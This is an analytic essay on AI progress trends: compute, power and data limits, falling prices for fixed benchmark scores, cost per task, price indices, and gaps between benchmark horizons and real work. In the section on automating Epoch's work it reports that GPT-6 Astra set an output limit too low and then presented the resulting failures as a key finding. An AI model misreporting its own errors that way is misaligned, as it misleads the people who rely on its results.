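Power is a harder limit because new capacity takes years to build. If training computation grows fivefold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed grows about 3.6-fold a year. If a training run needs one gigawatt at the start, a run of the same length four years later would need about 160 gigawatts, roughly a third of what the United States uses on average. Developers could train for longer or spread training over many sites, but neither would offset growth this fast for more than a year or two.

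Limited chip supply could reverse the contribution of cheaper hardware. According to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that computing power may become ten or more times as expensive because AI companies will outbid everyone else for it. Patel expects this to last until robots can expand the supply of chips. If computation per dollar fell tenfold over five years, the hardware row in the table above would change from +0.40 a year to −0.46. Under Moore's Law, by contrast, the price of a transistor kept falling.

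The supply of text is also limited. In pretraining, developers usually enlarge the model and the training data in equal proportion, so the data grow with the square root of computation. If computation grows fivefold each year, developers need 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years, which is faster than the supply of human writing grows. They can reuse text, generate it with other models or move computation to reinforcement learning, but these substitutes may bring smaller gains per unit of computation.

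Research labour is the one input whose outlook has improved. Companies can hire people only so fast, but they can run more copies of an AI model as soon as they have the chips. Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also notes that each new gain in efficiency takes more work than the last, so AI assistance would have to keep growing just to hold progress at its present pace. AI labour also runs on the same chips and electricity as experiments and training, so a developer that relies on it more becomes more dependent on the two inputs that are slowest to expand.

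## The price, speed and reliability of AI services

Cheaper chips and better algorithms also lower the price of using a trained model. Moore's 1965 forecast included a tenfold fall in cost within five years, or about 1.6-fold a year. The closest equivalent for AI is the price of a fixed level of performance, which, like task length, has a true zero.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's Law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024.

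Altman's example does not match the prices that Epoch AI collected, which fell fivefold, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini cost $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4, so Altman probably meant that model. But GPT-4o mini was not clearly as good as GPT-4, because human judges preferred its answers but it scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on MMLU in mid-2024 cost $2.19, a 17-fold drop from GPT-4's price.

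### Pricing a fixed score

To measure such a fall in price, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the prices over time. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. The table shows its data for models that reach GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

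| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year, and nearly all of that drop came in the first 14 months. The qualifying score is also a weak standard because it is only 8 points above guessing. Epoch AI's GPQA scores have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model can qualify or miss by luck.

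Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across all benchmarks and scores, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest rates are for the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and already cheap model. The fastest is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released within seven months. In that time the price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure extrapolates the slope to a full year.

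PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an often-repeated figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or more than 20-fold a year. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's table, so the figure is probably not independent confirmation of Epoch AI's data.

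### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept smaller profits or because models need less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They priced a whole benchmark run, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, and fitted

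ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

where s is the benchmark score and t is time in years. For a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To isolate the effect of competition, they fitted the equation again to open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so profit margins should be thin. They used the difference between the two rates to measure competition. They then divided the open-weight rate by the yearly fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder to algorithms, in which they included better training data.

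| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Hardware | Competition | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. Algorithms contribute most on both tests, while the share of competition varies a lot. The 90% intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap on both tests, so competition may have contributed nothing. The method assumes that open and closed models make technical progress at the same rate. If closed models improved faster because of secret methods, the difference would wrongly appear in the table as an effect of competition.

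There is too little data to fit a useful price trend for programming. Gundlach and colleagues had 13 prices for SWE-bench Verified, and their interval for the yearly change runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Gundlach and colleagues found much lower rates of price decline than Epoch AI's median. They attribute the gap to counting the tokens each model used, including far more models, and leaving out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped the data from before 2024. A more likely cause is that Epoch AI followed scores from the moment they set a record. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate depends on the score, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest group of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

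### The 2026 estimates

The newest large study, also from Epoch AI, is Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This is a 13-fold fall per year, or a halving every 3.2 months.

In the study's best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question. The price therefore fell 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 45-fold at the average rate.

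The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a record score falls by about 66% per quarter at first and by 32% per quarter after two years, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The decline for a given score is therefore not exponential, and the 13-fold average combines new scores with old ones. If developers set records less often, the average decline would slow even if each score's price followed the same path.

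One explanation in the study is a scarcity premium, which a developer can charge until rivals offer the same ability. It then has to cut its price, so the price falls faster than the cost of running the model. Moore plotted manufacturing costs, whereas outsiders can see only what AI companies charge. Training aimed at popular benchmarks could also lower the price of reaching a given score without making useful work cheaper.

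Estimates of the fall in costs vary less across the five benchmarks than across Epoch AI's earlier ones. Costs fell by 39 to 43% per quarter on game puzzles (about 7- to 9-fold a year) and by 50 to 52% on mathematics (about 16- to 19-fold a year). *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, estimated a faster decline. Using costs per task from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it put the cost of a given level of capability in August 2026 at about a thirtieth of the cost a year earlier.

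Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say the price of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These multiples compare how often prices halve, which puts computing at about 19 months per halving. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series ends in 2001 and that the AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. The comparison is therefore uneven, with three years of measurements for AI and about six decades for computing.

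### The densing law

One reason a given score gets cheaper is that smaller models can reach it. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a model with fewer of them needs less computation per token. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark performance. Density is the ratio of this count to the model's actual parameter count. MiniCPM-3-4B has about 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters.

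To find a model's effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models and fitted a scaling law for how their loss depends on parameters and training data. They then used stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. Working backwards through both curves converts any model's score into the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

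The team applied this to 29 open base models and fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date. The slope was 0.0073 per day, or a doubling every 95 days. The version published in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The rate changed little with the added models, although the same team made both estimates.

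The reference models are a weak point. The largest had 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 12 billion means extrapolating the first curve to 15 times that size. The calculation also assumes that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, whereas Meta's first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data. Higher density therefore partly reflects developers spending more on training once, which makes every later use cheaper.

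Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models were trained on benchmark questions, which inflates their measured density. Their density measure also counts only parameters, although a reasoning model can raise its score by generating more tokens, so they suggest measuring computation per answer in future. The team develops the MiniCPM models and trained the reference models on MiniCPM's data, so independent replication would be valuable.

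Density has not grown in the same way for factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to use parameters to store a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened. If the densing law held for such facts, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by 0.0129 a month. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found a monthly rise of 0.0013, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

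This is good evidence that the law covers reasoning and language skills but not stored facts. The difference matters more to a customer whose small model runs offline than to one whose small model can look up the museum's opening year with a search engine.

Doubling times can be misleading when a score is not on a ratio scale. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model a MacBook Pro can run went from 10 to 47 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in 24 months, and calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, twice the pace of Moore's Law. Two more doublings would bring the score to 188, but the index's maximum is 100.

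### Price per token and cost per task

Customers pay for tokens but want completed tasks. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price per token falls tenfold while a task uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves.

Newer models often use fewer tokens to reach the same score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives an example from Epoch AI's tests. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2, on its low-effort setting, reached the same score with 5 million. Even if each GPT-5.2 token had cost three times as much as an o4-mini token, the cost of the answers would have fallen by almost two thirds.

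While the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Costs rose because each new record needed a larger model or much longer reasoning. The wide range is based on only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark. When the researchers held the cost of the test constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but the difference on AIME was small.

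Figures from September 2026 also show frontier models getting more expensive to use. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports what Artificial Analysis paid per task to run its index. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.14 and its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut its token price for storing text for reuse by 75%. The newer model wrote longer answers and reasoned for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 points at roughly $1 per task, while Fable 5.1 scored 66 at about three and a half times the cost. Newer models have come out since, and two releases from one developer are too few to estimate a growth rate.

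*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold decline in market-wide token prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones. Both declines are much slower than the 3.2-month halving for a fixed score, as one would expect if buyers in each tier also got better models over time.

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two indexes of what customers pay per token. By October 2026, one had fallen 54% from a peak in late May, to less than $1 per million tokens, and the other had fallen 48% from a peak in late February. Measuring from a peak makes the declines look steeper. The indexes fell partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, but also because customers switched to cheaper models and because long sessions with AI agents reuse stored text, which costs less than new text. A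 customer who switches to a weaker model lowers the index without getting the same service for less.

### Speed, availability and consistency

A low price is worth little if the service is slow or often down. Besides accuracy, a customer can measure five aspects of service quality:

- Response time is the delay between a request and the first token of the answer, or the complete answer.
- Output speed is the number of tokens per second after the first one.
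- Availability is the share of time in which the service works. At 99.9%, it is down for about nine hours a year.
- The error rate is the share of requests that fail for technical reasons.
- Consistency means that a model performs equally well from day to day and from one provider to another.

Output speed, like the price per token, can mislead because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Suppose an older model starts after one second and generates a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second, so the customer waits 11 seconds. A reasoning model with the same starting delay that generates tokens four times as fast but needs 20,000 of them takes 101 seconds. In the mathematics example, GPT-5.2 would have finished in about a ninth of o4-mini's time if both had generated tokens at the same speed.

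Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If one request in a thousand fails and an agent makes a thousand requests, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The agent then has to detect the failure and retry the request, which adds time and tokens.

The price studies cannot show whether AI services have become faster or more reliable. Epoch AI's 2025 study lists output speed among the important features that its benchmarks leave out. Gundlach and colleagues recorded the lowest price for each model, but no matching data on delays, outages or errors. Their results do hint that developers care about speed. When they included models that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, perhaps because developers had designed some of those models for fast responses.

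To fit a trend, someone would have to send the same requests to the same services at regular intervals for several years. Downtime would be a more suitable measure than availability, because availability cannot exceed 100% but downtime could halve repeatedly.

On consistency, Li cites a test by Gao and colleagues (2025), who compared 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with Meta's original weights. The outputs of 11 services differed measurably, though they were not necessarily worse, and a single test cannot show a trend. The result also points to a possible flaw in the price data. A provider can cut costs by storing a model's parameters less precisely, which may lower its accuracy. If researchers combine the cheapest provider's price with a score measured elsewhere, they may record a price at which nobody could buy that performance.

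### Quality-adjusted price indices

Statistical agencies have long faced the problem of tracking computer prices as computers improve. If a typical computer costs $1,000 in two successive years but the second year's model is much better, the average price has not changed, yet buyers get more for their money. A quality-adjusted index is meant to measure the price of the same quality in both years.

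The simplest price index compares only models on sale in both periods. For AI, it would miss almost all of the decline in prices, which came from new models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose token price changed after release. Such an index would have stayed nearly flat through late 2025, while the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

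The other standard method, hedonic regression, estimates how much each characteristic adds to the price:

ln(price) = a + b₁·ln(x₁) + b₂·ln(x₂) + … + d(t)

For a computer, the x values could be processor speed and memory. Each period has its own constant, d(t), and the change in d(t) between periods gives the price change for a computer with fixed characteristics. Suppose b is 0.5 for speed, and next year's computer is twice as fast at the same price. At this year's prices, doubling the speed would multiply the price by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%.

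Gundlach and colleagues' equation is a hedonic regression with one characteristic, the benchmark score, and a steady trend in place of the separate constants. A full index for AI services would be based on the price of a completed task instead of the price of a token. It would also include response time, availability and consistency as characteristics, measured at the provider whose price is recorded.

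A price index for AI services would also need to weight tasks by their share of customers' spending. Suppose customers spend 80% of their money on tasks that only the newest models can do, at an unchanged price, and 20% on older tasks whose price falls to one-thirteenth. The index falls from 1 to 0.8 + 0.2/13, or about 0.82, an overall price drop of 18%, even though the older tasks became 92% cheaper.

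Each existing series has only half of what such an index needs. Roodman holds performance fixed but measures benchmark questions, not what customers spend on. The indexes Phillips reports track spending but do not adjust for quality. The index's weights would also need frequent updates. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, the spending-management company behind one of the two indexes, told Phillips that billions of dollars can move between providers within a month of a new model's release.

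## Whether the trends carry over to real work

The price of a benchmark answer matters to a customer only if models that do well on benchmarks also do well at work. Time horizons and capability scores depend on the same assumption. Benchmark results could be improving at the published rates while the usefulness of AI grows more slowly, or equally fast but from a much lower level.

If the tasks AI can complete at work are always a tenth as long as those it can complete on a benchmark, both lengths have the same doubling time, and AI reaches a given length later at work. If the ratio of benchmark length to work length keeps growing, the benchmark's doubling time is too short for real work.

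### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

METR's researchers acknowledged early on that their tasks are simpler than real ones. Computers score the tasks, resources are seldom scarce, and little changes while the AI works. Kwa and colleagues rated all tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model in their study completed more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates on the messier half rose about as fast as on the rest, so messiness lowered success rates without clearly slowing their growth.

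Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, have public solutions that may be in the training data. Memorised answers would make the measured horizons too long, and would exaggerate their growth if newer models had memorised more.

Lee notes that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Even benchmarks designed around economic value capture only part of this. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for one such benchmark, APEX-Agents, but its makers then used language models to make the tasks harder. In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, Epoch AI finds it unclear how well the resulting tasks represent actual work.

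### Success rates inside OpenAI

An AI company can avoid artificial tasks by studying what its own researchers ask AI agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers requests from January to July. OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI classifier to determine whether the agents had succeeded. Its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so these real tasks also lean towards work with a clear result.

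Success rates generally rose in that period, but a person stepped in to help the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

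Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. Among broader categories, agents did best at communication (69%), followed by analysis (58%) and research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

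OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If monitoring rose from half of the tasks to three quarters, with code for running models making up the rest, the success rate would rise from 52% to 66% without any improvement in the AI. OpenAI's September data show especially strong growth in monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates of the specific tasks listed above. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

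The success rate is also an incomplete measure of usefulness, because an agent that fails at half of its long tasks can still be very helpful if its failures are easy to spot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), agents worked 11 times as much per researcher in October as in May. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

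### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's data with benchmark forecasts. He also used a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons predicted from ECI scores are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

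Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work and that the gap between the two is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated from METR's chart.

The size of the gap depends partly on the nine-hour figure, which Naam predicted using a rule of thumb. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points, but this may not hold for newer models. The gap is still large without this prediction. Naam's version of METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times the figure for OpenAI.

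Familiarity with the project probably explains much of the rest. METR times people who are new to the code. OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the time a human would take, but an estimate for its researchers' daily work probably assumes someone who knows the project. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The same ratios would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and Google's to between 2-fold and 8-fold. Naam acknowledges that a difference of up to tenfold is expected but argues that the measured gaps are much larger.

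Ambiguous requests can also make the 80% horizon very short. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of tasks are impossible as the researcher described them. The agent must then complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% of all tasks, but only 59% of the rest to succeed on half. Naam raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, so such failures explain the remaining gap there only if the adjustment was too small.

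Neither explanation accounts for a widening gap, unless its effect grows over time.

### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the growth rate. The calculation below uses METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
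| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At that rate, and at 4.5 points per doubling, the benchmark-based horizon would have grown 4.4-fold in the same seven months. The gap between the two horizons therefore seems to have widened even at 50%, by a factor of about 1.7.

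The 80% horizon grew far more slowly in this calculation, which supports Naam, but the estimate is fragile. It extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. OpenAI also rounds its percentages, and with rounding alone, the 80% horizon could have been 9 to 17 minutes in March and 12 to 21 minutes in October, so it may have more than doubled or may have fallen. Rounding affects the 50% horizon much less, leaving a doubling time of four to six months.

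Naam's own comparison covers only four months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 2.2-fold in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide growth of that size or make it appear when there was none. The comparison is therefore still weak evidence of the long-run rate, though it is strong evidence of the present level.

The growth rate matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. A constant gap delays an exponential by a fixed time, the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the gap. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so the argument depends on the gap widening.

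The next table starts from Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI and assumes that the benchmark-based horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time for real work | Time until real work reaches today's benchmark level | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months | 25 months | 120-fold |
| 12 months | 5 years | 840-fold |

AI's capability on real work can grow exponentially and fast even as it falls further behind the benchmark. If that capability doubles every five months, the gap almost quadruples in two years, but real work reaches today's benchmark level only seven months later than it would with a constant gap. If it doubled only once a year, the benchmark would be a poor guide to when AI can take over a job.

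### Tasks that need judgment

OpenAI's agents get fairly specific requests, and high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of the text they produce. Choosing what to work on is a different skill from carrying out such requests. Kinniment and colleagues tested some skills of this kind in METR's November update. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

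Neither result gives a growth rate. A score of zero also cannot show how close the models came, just as FrontierMath could not measure the difference between GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was necessary.

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their output by the criteria it applies to employees.

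*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

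Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI, did not meet the employee standard either.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria first. Usefulness can also rise much faster than the score. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%, it produces fully acceptable work about 1% of the time. At 90% per criterion the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%.

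The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that AI already does well makes sense when the aim is to find out what it still can't do, but the average score then understates the improvement.

AI performance on messy work can improve quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*).

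The odds of success on this index rose about 25% a month, compared with 16 to 20% a month for OpenAI's two groups of tasks. But about half of the gain came from a single model, Claude Fable 5, which scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The index is good evidence that progress extends beyond tasks with automatic scoring, though AI still fell short on five out of six projects.

### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

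Most of the long trends cover work whose results a computer can check. The newer data on real work depend more on human judgment, but they go back a year at most.

| Series | Work it covers | How success is determined |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mainly self-contained software tasks | Mostly automatic scoring |
| ECI | Benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and other fields | Mostly answer keys and automatic tests |
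| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Predicting the company's own code | Comparison with the actual text |
| Price of a fixed score | Benchmark questions and games | Mostly answer keys and automatic tests |
| OpenAI's internal success rates | AI research tasks with a known outcome | AI classifier |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human evaluators |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Research, analysis and graphics | Standards for human employees |

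Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference between these kinds of work. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Running a ten-second test on a million attempts at a programming task takes about 116 days on one computer, or a few hours on a thousand. If each attempt instead took an expert half an hour to judge, a million would take one expert 250 working years. Some results also come too late to be useful for training, as when a researcher doesn't know for months whether a new direction was a good choice.

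A checker also helps after training, because an agent can test its work and try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A reliable test lets the agent identify a successful attempt instead of guessing which answer is right.

This may be why AI does better on some real projects than its measured time horizon implies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs or finding security flaws. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgment. Cotra gives the examples of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months to build. The agents' versions were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. The gap between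 benchmarks and real work therefore varies with the type of work, and on very well-specified projects AI can even do better than its benchmark results would predict.

Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Automatic scoring alone is not enough to speed up progress, since WeirdML is scored automatically and progress on it has stayed steady. Developers also have to train for the kind of task in question, and they have the strongest reason to do so when correct answers are easy to verify and valuable to customers.

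## How well extrapolated trends have predicted later data

No AI trend has a long enough record to show how far ahead it can be reliably extrapolated, so researchers have tested extrapolation on older technologies with decades of price data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year, so cost = B·e^(−at), where t is time. In 1936, Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs, proposed what is now called Wright's law, cost = B·x^(−w), where x is the total number of units produced so far. Under this rule, each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Unlike Wright's law, Moore's law predicts that costs would keep falling even if production stopped.

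Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each past year in turn, they used only the data up to that year to forecast later years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, as formulas with too many parameters typically do, so they dropped it. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

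Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If production is x = A·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law, in which cost is proportional to e^(−at), makes cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with w = a/g. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values of w cluster tightly around a/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

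If total production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, both laws fit perfectly. If annual production then stops growing, the cost ten years later would be 18% of its level when growth stopped under Moore's law, and 47% under Wright's law. Data can distinguish the two laws only when production growth changes, and the 62 technologies included too few such cases.

For AI, the closest equivalent of cumulative production is probably the total computation used for training. It has also grown roughly exponentially, so a capability trend could depend on time, computation or both. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation, so computation cannot be the whole explanation. But spending and power are limited, so assuming that the trend depends on time alone would be risky.

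### How forecast errors grow

Nagy and colleagues extended a line fitted to all the past data, so a forecast could start well above or below the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest value instead. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, it raises the model's cost forecasts for all later years by 10%. An ordinary regression would predict that the cost returns to the trend line the following year.

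A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, and since each has variance K², together they contribute K²τ. The drift is also uncertain. An estimate based on m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². Adding the two and taking the square root gives

standard error = K·√(τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.5, six years of data and a forecast three years ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.5·√(3 + 9/6) = 1.06 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of e^1.06, or about 2.9. About two thirds of the time, the true value should lie between a third of the forecast and three times the forecast. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2.9 in about 11 months, so a forecast can miss the level by that factor and still give a useful estimate of when the quantity will reach a given level.

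The simple formula understates the error, partly because it assumes that K is known. Estimating K from the same six years multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3, which raises the error factor to 3.9.

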